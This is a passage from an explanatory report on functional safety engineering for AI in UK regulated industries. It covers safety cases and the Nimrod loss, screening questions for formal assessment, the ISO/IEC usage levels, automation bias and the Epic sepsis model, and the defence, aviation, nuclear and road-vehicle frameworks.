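### What testing alone would need

It would be convenient if the company could simply test the function until it was sure. Call the probability of failure per demand *p*. If the demands are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true probability is no higher than *p*, the company needs enough demands that a function this unreliable would get through them all only 5% of the time:

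(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. For a probability of 0.0002, the company needs about 15,000 demands without a failure. If the function fails once, the total rises to about 24,000.

One vessel would take 30,000 years to produce 15,000 real demands. A test rig could simulate that many in weeks, but the simulated demands would have to represent the conditions the function will meet in service, including dirty sensors and ageing valves. Repeating the same pressure spike 15,000 times would reveal little about the software, because it will normally respond the same way each time.

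Experience in the field can help. Lundteigen cites a suggestion by Exida, a certification company, that a manufacturer needs 30 million hours of operation across at least ten applications before it can rely on a device's record. With 1,000 devices in continuous use, that takes about 3.4 years. The manufacturer also needs reliable failure reports from customers, and a hardware or software upgrade can invalidate the earlier data.

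Standards also require evidence about how the developer built the system, because tests can miss systematic faults. Parts that wear out fail at random, and engineers can estimate how often. A systematic fault, such as a wrong specification, is present in every copy from the start. If someone specifies the wrong shutdown pressure, the shutdown function can pass every test against that specification and still let the pressure vessel burst.

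The required rigour rises with the integrity level. A table on design from IEC 61508, which Lundteigen reproduces, requires developers to document each step at every level, but the documentation must be much more effective at SIL 4 than at SIL 1. Developers must also use at least one technique from a list that includes simulation, inspection and mathematically formal methods. The table recommends formal methods from SIL 2 upwards, but developers can choose another technique from the list even at SIL 4.

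This evidence is indirect. Careful reviews make faults less likely, but nobody can convert a record of them into a failure probability of 0.0002. Some of this evidence is also hard to produce for machine learning, where a developer may be unable to trace a requirement to a particular piece of software.

### The safety case, acceptance and monitoring

The safety case brings the evidence together. For the vessel, the main claim might be that the risk from excess pressure is tolerable and ALARP. The HAZOP records would support the claim that the team found the causes of excess pressure. Reliability calculations, tests and development records would support the failure probability of 0.0002, and a design review would support the claim that the barriers are independent.

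Def Stan 00-056 requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", supported by different kinds of evidence so that one error does not undermine the whole case. Contractors must also use methods capable of finding evidence that the system does not meet its safety requirements. They summarise the argument in a safety case report. If evidence is missing, they must explain in the report why the system can operate anyway and how to limit the remaining risk. A shorter command summary gives the commanding officer the assumptions and limits that matter when using the system.

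Two kinds of auditor may then review the work. The contractor appoints a safety auditor, independent of the staff under audit, to check that they followed the agreed safety plan. The Ministry of Defence may appoint its own independent safety auditor, who can also question whether the plan was adequate.

The process industry uses a "functional safety assessment", also shortened to FSA but unrelated to the maritime method. One must take place before a plant starts up, and others must follow at regular intervals, for example every five years. Lundteigen estimates that one or two people need a few days to prepare and a day or two for the visit and interviews. In that time they can check samples of the main documents and question the engineers, but they cannot repeat the analysis.

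In the next step, acceptance, the accountable person decides whether the risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and remains responsible for it afterwards. Besides accepting or rejecting the risk outright, the Ministry of Defence can, for operational reasons, limit how a system is used or decline a change that would restore its safety. It is less detached than a civil regulator because it also needs the equipment.

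Once the system is in service, the contractor collects reports of accidents, near misses and defects and compares them with the assumptions in the safety case. Suppose the vessel's outlet valve turns out to close twice a year, four times as often as expected. Even if both barriers work as well as predicted, the frequency of a fatal burst is then 1 in 25,000 a year, four times the tolerable limit. The function has also moved from low to high demand, so the team must assess it against the high-demand column of the table. The team must do the same kind of review when the system's design or use changes.

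### Setting goals or setting rules

Def Stan 00-056 is a goal-setting standard. The contractor must show that the system is safe, but can choose any methods it can justify. The goals are compulsory. In the 2023 issue, the ministry changed "should" to "shall" throughout the requirements to remove any commercial ambiguity, although a contract can leave out clauses that do not apply.

A prescriptive regime requires companies to follow set rules. A rule might specify the size of relief valve for a vessel of a given volume. An inspector can check compliance quickly, and a small company doesn't need to write an argument. But the rules cover only what their writers foresaw, so a plant can comply with all of them and still be dangerous. Goal-setting works better for new technology, for which there may be no rules yet, but it demands much more of the people who write and review the argument.

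Some standards, such as MIL-STD-882E, the American military standard for system safety, prescribe a process. In its guidance on Def Stan 00-056, the Ministry of Defence explains that a contractor who follows MIL-STD-882E should produce much of the necessary evidence but no safety case. The contractor has to add the structured argument. A British buyer of American equipment could therefore receive a complete set of MIL-STD-882E documents without a safety case.

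In practice the two approaches overlap. A defence contractor can propose that compliance with product regulations is enough to meet some safety requirements, and IEC 61508 combines a risk-based target with prescribed development techniques.

### The Nimrod safety case

An RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft had a safety case, completed in 2005, when it caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. The fire started after the aircraft refuelled in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

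*The Nimrod Review* (2009) reported the findings of an independent inquiry into the loss. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry, summed up those findings in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. The RAF had outsourced the safety case to the aircraft's original manufacturers. Nobody who flew or maintained Nimrods at their home base took part, and very few people there knew that the safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, remained open or poorly controlled. The safety case cost more than £400,000 and took nearly four years, according to passages from the Review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

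The underlying problem was that people had already decided the Nimrod was safe, and a HAZOP or a hazard log is of little use to a team that does not expect to find anything. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the Review as saying that those involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and that the safety case became "a paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise".

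Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. They were long and obscure, gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and described old aircraft as they had been designed, ignoring their deterioration. Auditors checked the process but neglected the substance. Similar faults had appeared earlier outside the armed forces. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London heard that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

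Diagrams can make the problem worse. Many engineers draw safety arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, which breaks a main claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. Haddon-Cave had seen some of these diagrams run to yards long, and warned that people take false comfort in complexity. He also cited the safety researcher Tim Kelly, who warned against judging an argument by the number of boxes or colours in its diagram.

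### The defence of safety cases

The Review did not recommend abolishing safety cases, and concluded that a properly prepared one would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss of the aircraft. No one can be certain of that, but the danger was not obscure, because fuel pipes ran close to very hot ones and the aircraft had a history of leaks.

Haddon-Cave recommended that the services write their own safety cases, with a major role for front-line staff, and keep them short, readable and proportionate to the risk. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that authors would concentrate on managing risk and stop assuming safety. In 2017 he still called safety cases "invaluable", if people use them properly. He based this view on experience and argument, not on a comparison of accident rates with and without safety cases.

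British regulators have kept safety cases. Current guidance from a civil regulator includes the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022). The Military Aviation Authority's manual on safety cases for air systems, *MASSC*, includes a chapter on pitfalls based on Nimrod and on Kelly's work. In military aviation, the senior officer responsible for operating an aircraft is now accountable for its safety case, and contractors supply "safety assessments" to support it, which is close to what Haddon-Cave wanted. However, the new name did not catch on, and under Def Stan 00-056 contractors still write safety cases arguing that a system is safe.

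Engineers have also tried to make the argument harder to rig. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from a professional network called the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), covers common biases and how authors and reviewers can use counter-arguments to test a case. It allows for early cases to contain claims with no evidence yet, but calls for critical review so that these claims do not become self-fulfilling. Such guidance helps a team that wants to find problems, but if a team doesn't, the main protection is an assessor who knows the system well enough to object and has the authority to be heard. A client can also do a quick check by asking the people who operate the system whether they have read the safety case and whether it covers the hazards that worry them most.

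## Deciding which safety concerns need formal assessment

Few organisations could afford a safety case as expensive as the Nimrod's for every AI system they use. Most systems don't need a formal safety assessment, but someone has to decide which ones do and write down why. For most systems, asking five questions in order is enough to decide.

| Question | What to do with the answer | Where it comes from |
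|---|---|---|
| 1. Does a law, regulator or contract require a formal assessment? | If yes, arrange one, and use the other questions to set its scope | The legal regimes themselves |
| 2. Can a wrong, late or missing output lead to injury or environmental damage? | If no, record the reason and stop | IEC 61508's definition of harm, combined with HAZOP-style guidewords |
| 3. Does the AI perform, support or disable a safety function? | If yes, plan for a formal assessment | ISO/IEC's usage levels, explained below |
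| 4. What independent barrier would catch the error, and has anyone shown that it works? | With a proven barrier, concentrate the formal work on the barrier; without one, assess the AI formally too | ISO/IEC's design patterns; the demand for proof is an addition |
| 5. Can a different design remove the dependence on the AI? | If yes, change the design and return to question 2 | IEC 61508's order of priority for reducing risk |

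No standard contains this sequence. The order and the stopping points are a synthesis, and a team can adapt them to its own industry.

Legal duties come first because no engineering argument can remove them. What triggers these duties varies. For example, some British duties apply to particular industries, while the EU's test is whether an AI system is a "safety component".

To answer question 2, the team should trace the system's output to the last person or machine that acts on it. Under IEC 61508, a risk assessment covers reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, so the team should not answer no just because staff aren't supposed to rely on the output for that purpose.

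Question 4 often takes the most work. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) describes three ways to guard against machine learning errors. A simpler, non-AI function can take over when it detects danger, a supervisor function can keep the AI's actions within safe limits, or, if neither is available, several models can vote. Models trained on the same data can share a mistake, so Egawa and Mariani recommend using different teams, training data and sensors. A barrier is independent only if it still works when the AI has gone wrong. To prove this, someone has to cause the fault on purpose and check whether the barrier responds.

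Question 5 comes from IEC 61508, under which designers should try to make equipment inherently safe before adding protection. British defence contractors are also expected to do this. The question comes last because a team has to find the dependence before removing it, but the team should ask the question before buying anything.

### The ISO/IEC classification

The most detailed published guidance on question 3 is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually called TR 5469. India has adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). One of the report's two ways of sorting AI is by usage level, which describes how close the AI is to an electronic safety function.

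| Usage level | Position of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside a safety-related system, where it can make automated decisions about the system's function | A camera model that stops a press when it detects a hand |
| A2 | Inside a safety-related system, but unable to make such decisions | A model that diagnoses faults in the system |
| B1 | Used only to develop a safety-related system, where the resulting function can make automated decisions | A tool that writes code for an automatic shutdown |
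| B2 | Used only in development, where the resulting function cannot make automated decisions | A tool that helps write a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A model that changes how often a safety system has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | Software confined to a "sandbox" |

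The examples for A2, C and D come from ISO/IEC, and the others are illustrations.

The technology class describes how far developers can meet existing functional safety standards:

- **Class I:** Developers can build and review the technology under existing standards. A simple linear formula whose values engineers set by hand would usually qualify.
- **Class II:** Existing standards cover only part of the work, but developers can identify extra requirements and methods for the rest.
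- **Class III:** Existing standards do not work, and no known methods fill the gap.

One product can contain components of different classes. In a neural network, for example, the code libraries may be Class I while the trained model is Class II or III.

At levels A1 to C, developers can apply existing standards to Class I technology but must add requirements for Class II. For Class III, ISO/IEC knew of no adequate set of methods when it published the report in January 2024. At level D, existing ways of reducing risk are enough for every class. Level D is also the only level at which the AI may keep learning after it enters service.

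A developer with a deep neural network therefore has a strong incentive to claim level D. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) claims it for a system that would warn operators about leaks while a ship takes on hydrogen fuel. Two models estimate the leak rate and forecast where the gas will spread. A separate, conventional emergency shutdown acts if the gas becomes concentrated enough to burn.

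Level C looks like a better fit than level D, which Flehmig and colleagues chose because the shutdown works regardless of the AI. They want operators to act on the AI's forecast and so avoid a shutdown. That changes how often the shutdown has to act, which is TR 5469's example of level C. The AI and the shutdown also use the same sensor data, so a sensor that reads too low could cause errors in both. At level C, the developers would have to meet extra requirements if their models were Class II, and could not let the models learn in service.

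ISO/IEC presents the scheme only as an example, and a technical report sets no requirements, so a supplier's claim to "comply with TR 5469" means little. The scheme also measures how close an AI system is to a safety function, not how much harm the system could do. For example, a chatbot that gives a worker the wrong first aid for an acid burn may be far from any electronic safety function. Question 2 comes before question 3 because the scheme can miss such harms.

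ISO/IEC is developing a successor, TS 22440, in three parts. Part 1 will contain requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, says they are intended for use with existing functional safety standards. BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, the British notice, says that Part 2 will give guidance and that specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together. Part 3 contains worked examples, and the comment period on its committee draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as under development. A buyer can use the drafts to prepare questions for a supplier, but should not write them into a contract as if they were final.

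### Four systems

**A staff-policy chatbot** answers questions about leave, expenses and working hours. A wrong answer about parental leave could cost someone money, which is a matter for AI assurance, but it won't injure anyone. The answer to question 2 changes if the staff handbook also explains what to do after a chemical splash. The company could remove those pages and have the chatbot direct such questions to the official procedure. It should then test the chatbot with emergency questions, because a language model can answer from its training even without the handbook. If the chatbot passes, it needs no formal safety assessment.

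An AI assistant that drafts permits to work at a chemical plant could put workers in danger. A permit to work authorises a dangerous job in writing, such as opening a pipe, and lists the valves and power supplies that workers must isolate first. If the assistant leaves out a valve, a fitter could open a pipe full of acid. Some permits also allow staff to switch off a gas detector during welding, so a bad draft could help disable a safety function. IEC 61508's definition of a safety function includes non-technical measures, and a permit procedure can be one. In IET's *Six Honest Serving Men of AI Functional Safety*, the engineer Russell Bee uses AI approval of permits as an example of "safety-adjacent" software, which can affect safety although it wasn't developed to functional safety standards.

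The supervisor who signs the permit is a weak barrier if they see only the draft. A fitter who checks the pressure gauge before opening the pipe is a stronger barrier, because the gauge reading does not depend on the draft. The plant could also take the isolations from a list that engineers have approved for each pipe, and let the assistant fill in the rest of the permit. Even then, the plant should formally assess the whole permit process, including the assistant, because an error could kill someone and every barrier still relies on people.

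**The hospital deterioration warning** in Wigan already falls under the NHS clinical safety standards, so question 1 points to a formal assessment. The other questions show what the assessment should cover. A missing alert can delay treatment. NEWS2, the simpler score, is calculated separately from the model and is a possible barrier. However, both will miss a deterioration if staff don't record observations. Staff may also pay less attention to NEWS2 once they have a model with fewer false alarms. The hospital should check whether staff still respond to a high NEWS2 score when the model shows no alert. It could also reduce the risk from missing observations by displaying the age of each reading and raising an alarm when observations are overdue.

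A driverless forklift can crush someone, so the whole forklift needs a formal assessment. The design determines how much of the AI that assessment must cover. If a camera model detects pedestrians and applies the brakes, the AI performs the safety function and is at level A1. If the AI only steers, and a conventional laser scanner and controller stop the forklift, the AI is at level C, because its choice of route affects how often the scanner has to act.

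The scanner may depend on the AI in a less obvious way. The distance a truck needs to stop is

*d* = *vt* + *v*² ÷ 2*a*

where *v* is its speed, *t* the time before the brakes act and *a* the deceleration. Suppose the scanner detects people 4 metres ahead, the brakes act after 0.5 seconds and the truck slows at 1 metre per second squared. At 2 metres per second, the truck stops in 3 metres. If new navigation software lets it travel at 3 metres per second, it needs 6 metres and will hit a person whom the scanner has correctly detected. The company can prevent this with a speed limiter that the AI cannot change. It would then need to assess the scanner, controller, brakes and limiter against functional safety standards, but not prove that the steering model never makes a mistake.

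### The argument that a human decides

The person who makes the final decision can prevent some of the harm that advisory software might cause. For example, a nurse can see that a patient looks grey and confused, which a model working from the electronic record may miss. Suppliers often go further and argue that the software cannot cause harm because a person makes the decision. This relies on the person as a barrier, so answering question 4 requires evidence that the barrier works.

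One reason for doubt is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US regulator of medical devices, says this bias can lead people to follow bad advice or to fail to act because the software did not prompt them. The second error is easy to overlook in a review that examines only the software's alerts. FDA considers the bias worse in urgent situations, when people have less time to consider other information.

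FDA cites a single conference paper from 2004 for that point. The effect is plausible, but the guidance gives no figure for how often a nurse or supervisor will miss an error, so an organisation has to measure this itself. That rate can determine whether a tool makes work safer. Suppose a plant issues 2,000 permits a year. When people draft them, 2% omit an isolation and supervisors catch 95% of the omissions, so two bad permits get through. An AI assistant halves the omission rate to 1%. If supervisors come to trust the drafts and catch only 80% of the omissions, four bad permits get through, and the plant is more dangerous even though the drafts are better. Supervisors would have to catch at least 90% of the omissions to keep the number at two or fewer.

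The plant can find its own figure by deliberately leaving items out of practice drafts and counting how many of the omissions the supervisors notice. It should repeat the exercise after a few months, when the novelty has worn off.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 warns that human oversight sometimes fails to reduce risk enough and can add new risks. Its example is a driver who takes over from a cautious automated vehicle without realising that there is black ice on the road.

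The argument is strongest when the person has time to think, knows what the software based its advice on, and can check it against something else. FDA uses similar conditions to decide which clinical software to leave unregulated. It recommends that developers identify the input data, describe how they validated the software, and show users when data are missing or corrupted. In Wigan, the hospital could count on a nurse to catch an error only if the nurse could see which laboratory results are real and which the model filled in.

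### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, needs rapid treatment, and hospitals use software to spot it early. Epic, an American supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of the model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. The stays took place between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays.

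Epic's sepsis model scored 0.63 on a measure of discrimination where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, substantially worse than Epic had reported. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) notes that the model's sensitivity was 33%, meaning it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and that only 12% of its alerts were correct. Those rates imply alerts in nearly one in five hospital stays, with about seven false alarms for each correct one.

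Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The disagreement was partly about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but objected that it defined sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical use.

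The "human decides" argument is weak here. Doctors could reject a false alarm, though doing so took time and attention, but they had nothing to review when the model failed to raise an alert. The study could not show how many patients the missing alerts harmed, because doctors may have recognised sepsis without the model.

Those results are for the original version, which Epic followed in 2022 with a second version that uses a different type of model and can be tuned by each hospital to its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The second version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 for discrimination and beat the original at every site. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still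 had the original.

The new version still produces many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to review 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would develop within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a similar result in another validation, with about 24 false alerts for each correct one when the researchers counted every prediction separately.

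The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 between hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss far more patients than it expected. The model also cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. At the University of Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria before a reliable score was available. A safety assessor would treat this as a missing output and ask what else would catch those patients.

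Since 2016, US law has excluded decision support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. One is that clinicians must be able to review the basis for a recommendation themselves, without relying primarily on the software. In January 2026, FDA relaxed its guidance on software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. But FDA still lists software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a device, along with software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings to warn of deterioration, so the Wigan model would probably count as a device in the United States.

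The guidance is not binding, and as the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out, FDA has still not explained when a decision becomes "time critical". A sepsis alarm clearly involves time-critical decisions, but a supplier whose software predicts problems several days ahead would do better to ask FDA than to assume the software is exempt.

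### Errors in both directions

A team can send too many systems for formal assessment. If it treats the staff chatbot like an emergency shutdown system, engineers will spend weeks on something that cannot hurt anyone and have less time for the forklift. They may also be unable to finish the assessment, because there is no accepted method for putting a Class III model inside a safety function. Managers who see this may start calling their systems "advisory" to avoid assessment.

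Under-classifying a concern is more dangerous than over-classifying it. It is also harder to notice, because an unassessed hazard may stay hidden until someone gets hurt, while the extra spending from over-classification appears in the budget. Common causes include accepting the label "advisory" without asking what users do with the system's output, relying on a barrier that nobody has tested, and assuming that a system is harmless because it has no direct connection to machinery.

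When the team is unsure whether a concern needs formal assessment, IET's advice to take a precautionary approach where consequences could be severe and uncertain is sensible. This can mean a short hazard study with people who know the work, rather than a full safety case. Such a study will often show whether a serious accident is possible, and it costs little compared with an unnecessary formal assessment or a missed hazard.

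The team should record its answers, its evidence and the name of the person who owns the decision. That person should reopen it when any of the following changes:

- **The software:** a new model, further training, a different threshold or a supplier's update. IET recommends controlling changes to data and third-party code as well as to the AI algorithm.
- **The use:** new users, a new site or more authority, such as a permit assistant that moves from drafting to approving.
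- **The barriers:** a hospital withdraws NEWS2, or a plant stops checking isolations at the pipe.
- **The surroundings:** ISO/IEC gives the example of a machine that runs faster than its model allows for, so the safe distance changes although the sensor readings look the same.
- **The evidence or the rules:** an accident, a near miss, a poor validation result or new guidance from a regulator.

Some of these changes happen unannounced. For example, supervisors may gradually stop reading the drafts they sign, and no software log will record it. The owner should therefore set a review date even if nothing appears to have changed, and spend part of the review watching people use the system.

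## UK frameworks and where each hands safety to a formal regime

The UK has no single regulator for AI safety. A law, regulator or contract may require a formal assessment, depending on the industry and sometimes on the supplier's stated purpose for the product. A company that sells the same camera to the army, a hospital and a council could therefore face three different procedures. Only some of these specify when to pass a safety problem to a separate regime.

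### Defence

The clearest clauses handing safety to a formal regime are in defence. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, sets policy for the ministry's AI projects. All ministry staff must apply the directions in Part 1 throughout a system's life, from early research to disposal. They must also have the same confidence in AI from suppliers as in AI that the ministry develops itself.

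The ministry defines dependability as how much a user can rely on the "safe, secure and correct operation of the system" in a given context. It deliberately gives no scale for measuring it. Risk owners must judge whether the evidence is good enough for how much users will rely on the system, so two teams could accept the same software on quite different evidence.

The policy's scope is much wider than safety. The ministry's examples include software that recognises objects in surveillance images, learning algorithms in command systems and autonomous vehicles, language models in human resources, and decision support for tasks such as logistics planning. The policy excludes public search engines, predictive text on commercial phones, and office tools such as Microsoft Copilot "where the risk associated with the resulting material is low". Because of that condition, the exclusion covers an officer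 using Copilot to tidy up meeting minutes, but probably not one using it to draft instructions for draining an aircraft's fuel tanks.

JSP 936 covers safety and AI assurance in separate sections. The safety section requires teams to analyse any safety risks peculiar to AI, include them in the wider system's safety case and manage them throughout the system's life. As part of this, teams must show, "where appropriate", that the whole system meets Def Stan 00-056 and that its software meets a separate safety standard, Def Stan 00-055.

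The ministry doesn't define "where appropriate", so a reluctant project team could use the phrase to avoid both standards. The part on requirements is stricter. Teams must carry out a hazard analysis, and any new hazards that the AI introduces "must be passed back up to system-level safety processes". Suppose a drone uses a camera model to choose where to land, and the AI team finds that it sometimes mistakes still water for tarmac. Even if the team retrains the model, it has to tell the people responsible for the whole drone's safety, who might add a second sensor or forbid landings near water.

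The ministry treats AI assurance as an addition to ordinary software assurance. With conventional code, an engineer can trace a requirement such as "do not land within 30 metres of a person" to the lines that implement it. A trained model has no such lines, so the team must show that the training algorithm and the data together meet the intent. The ministry calls the remaining doubt "assurance risk" and says that where it is too great, "AI must not be adopted". A team may therefore have to give up on AI before anyone writes a safety case.

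The ministry also lets a team argue that an AI system is no riskier than the person or technology it replaces, but that argument may not be enough under Def Stan 00-056. Suppose human planners choose routes on which one vehicle in 10,000 rolls over, and an AI planner does as well. If a cheap check against slope maps would halve the rollovers, the risk is not yet as low as reasonably practicable, and the contractor would have to add the check.

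The ministry says the software standard, Def Stan 00-055, covers machine learning and conventional software but may need additions for other kinds of AI. JSP 936 counts fuzzy logic, genetic algorithms and swarming algorithms as AI, so a supplier of swarm-control software may have to agree extra safety requirements with the ministry.

### Applying JSP 936

In the cover note, the ministry describes JSP 936 as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot comply should understand the risk and plan how they will become compliant. The ministry also promised to review the policy at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026.

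Suppliers have had less help than ministry staff. Part 2 explains how to comply, but in July 2025 *Supporting Resources*, a web page for a set of discussion cards on military AI ethics, still described it as unavailable to the public. The ministry's Defence AI Centre has also produced an AI Practitioner's Handbook. The law firm Burges Salmon considers the handbook an important sign of what the ministry will expect, although its legal and ethical content was unfinished when the firm wrote about it.

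In *AI Assurance in UK Defence: Challenges in Operationalising JSP 936* (2026), Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the requirements in Part 1 of JSP 936 and identified eight areas of difficulty. A summary on the news aggregator PulseAugur, *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, mentions four of them: whether the evidence and argument are adequate, how to manage the evidence, how people and AI interact, and ethics. Cockburn and Farrow concluded that JSP 936 is a foundation for governance, but that the ministry needs better methods, guidance and organisational skills to apply it.

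This is an interpretation of the text, so it cannot show how often real projects get stuck, but the text does support the concern about evidence. The ministry repeatedly asks for confidence "commensurate" with the risk, yet a project manager cannot learn from Part 1 whether 1,000 test flights are enough. Monitoring is similarly open-ended, because the ministry requires teams to check performance "at an appropriate rate". *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the American think tank CSIS, notes that contracts do not yet make this duty concrete. A buyer can fix that by stating in the contract how often to check performance, what to measure and the threshold for withdrawing the system.

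In JSP 936, which has no numbered risk tiers, the nearest thing to a top tier is AI whose risk the team assesses as "major" or above. For these components, the Ministry of Defence recommends that senior people agree and record why AI is preferable to existing technology. Each part of the ministry has a Responsible AI Senior Officer for this kind of governance, and the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025) describes their work. These officers oversee the use of AI in general, but only the accountable person under Def Stan 00-056 can accept a safety risk.

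### Military aviation

Anyone who puts AI into a military aircraft must also satisfy the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), which regulates military flying. Its notice *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025, MAA/RN/2025/04) gives guidance to everyone the MAA regulates. It covers AI in safety-related systems and in other digital systems that can affect how an aircraft flies, its engines or its safety features. It does not cover logistics and administrative software, although the MAA suggests that the notice's principles may be useful there too.

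The notice creates no new approval for AI. An applicant with a certified aircraft should raise a Military Certification Review Item, a document that sets out how it will assure the AI, and get the MAA's agreement. Air traffic equipment has a similar procedure. For drones that don't need certification, the MAA recommends early discussions and adjusts its scrutiny to the risk to life. The notice calls the applicant's plan an "AI assurance approach", but the evidence goes into a safety case, so a report on fairness or privacy would not meet the requirement.

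The MAA recommends that early users of machine learning train their models on large, high-quality datasets with the most suitable method, such as supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. They should then freeze the model before integrating it into the aircraft. A frozen model is easier to assess because engineers can test the same version that will fly. A model that keeps learning may behave differently a month later, and the MAA expects "significant certification challenges" if such a model performs a safety function.

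The MAA also suggests surrounding the AI with safety monitors built by conventional methods. For example, a model might control an engine's fuel flow while a simple, separate program stops the flow from exceeding a fixed limit. Engineers can then concentrate their strongest evidence on the limiter. They still have to decide what the limiter should do when the model commands too much fuel. Shutting down the engine may be safe on the ground but disastrous just after take-off, so the limiter may have to keep the engine running at a safe setting.

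The MAA does not let a supplier avoid all this by testing the model more. It says that testing an AI system in every foreseeable condition is infeasible, and that testing is "no substitute for appropriate development assurance", meaning evidence that the developer specified, built and checked the system properly. It says the same of complex conventional software. For example, a controller with ten inputs that can each take 100 values has 100¹⁰, or 100 billion billion, possible input combinations. Trying them all at a million tests a second would take about three million years, and a camera image has far more than ten inputs.

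Development assurance is difficult too, because the usual methods rely on detailed requirements that machine learning lacks. The MAA admits that the resulting risks may be hard to quantify, and that it cannot yet prescribe a way to resolve them without changing the system's architecture. If no suitable standard exists, an applicant must still gather evidence, watch the system in service for signs that it is unsafe, and guard against odd behaviour.

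The MAA refers applicants to a standard that two aviation standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE, are writing for safety-related products that use AI. According to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), it was still a draft on 2 October 2026, with publication planned for 31 December. Until it is published, a supplier's best course is to ask the MAA what evidence it will accept before choosing the model.

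### Nuclear sites and roads

The licence needed to run a nuclear site requires the operator to produce safety cases and to control changes to the plant according to their importance for safety. These conditions apply to an AI system that helps control a cooling pump just as they apply to a new valve, and there is no separate route for AI. For the most significant changes, the Office for Nuclear Regulation can require the operator to get permission before going ahead.

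On a nuclear site, the work starts inside the formal regime, so no clause marks a handover. The operator has to classify a system by what would happen if it failed, whether or not it is called AI. Using AI does affect how hard the safety case is to write, which is the subject of Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report available on the regulator's website. An AI tool that summarises staff training records may need no safety case, provided nobody uses the summaries to decide who can operate the reactor.

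The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets an explicit test for road vehicles. A vehicle satisfies it if its maker intends a feature to let the vehicle travel autonomously and the vehicle can do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and no person is monitoring it to intervene immediately. A lane-keeping system that needs the driver to watch the road is therefore outside the test, however advanced its software, and a carmaker cannot sell it as self-driving without authorisation.

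The transport secretary decides whether to authorise a vehicle, and must take account of a statement of safety principles. Under the Act, those principles must be designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is higher than that of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. An authorised vehicle must also have a company responsible for how it drives, and the government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

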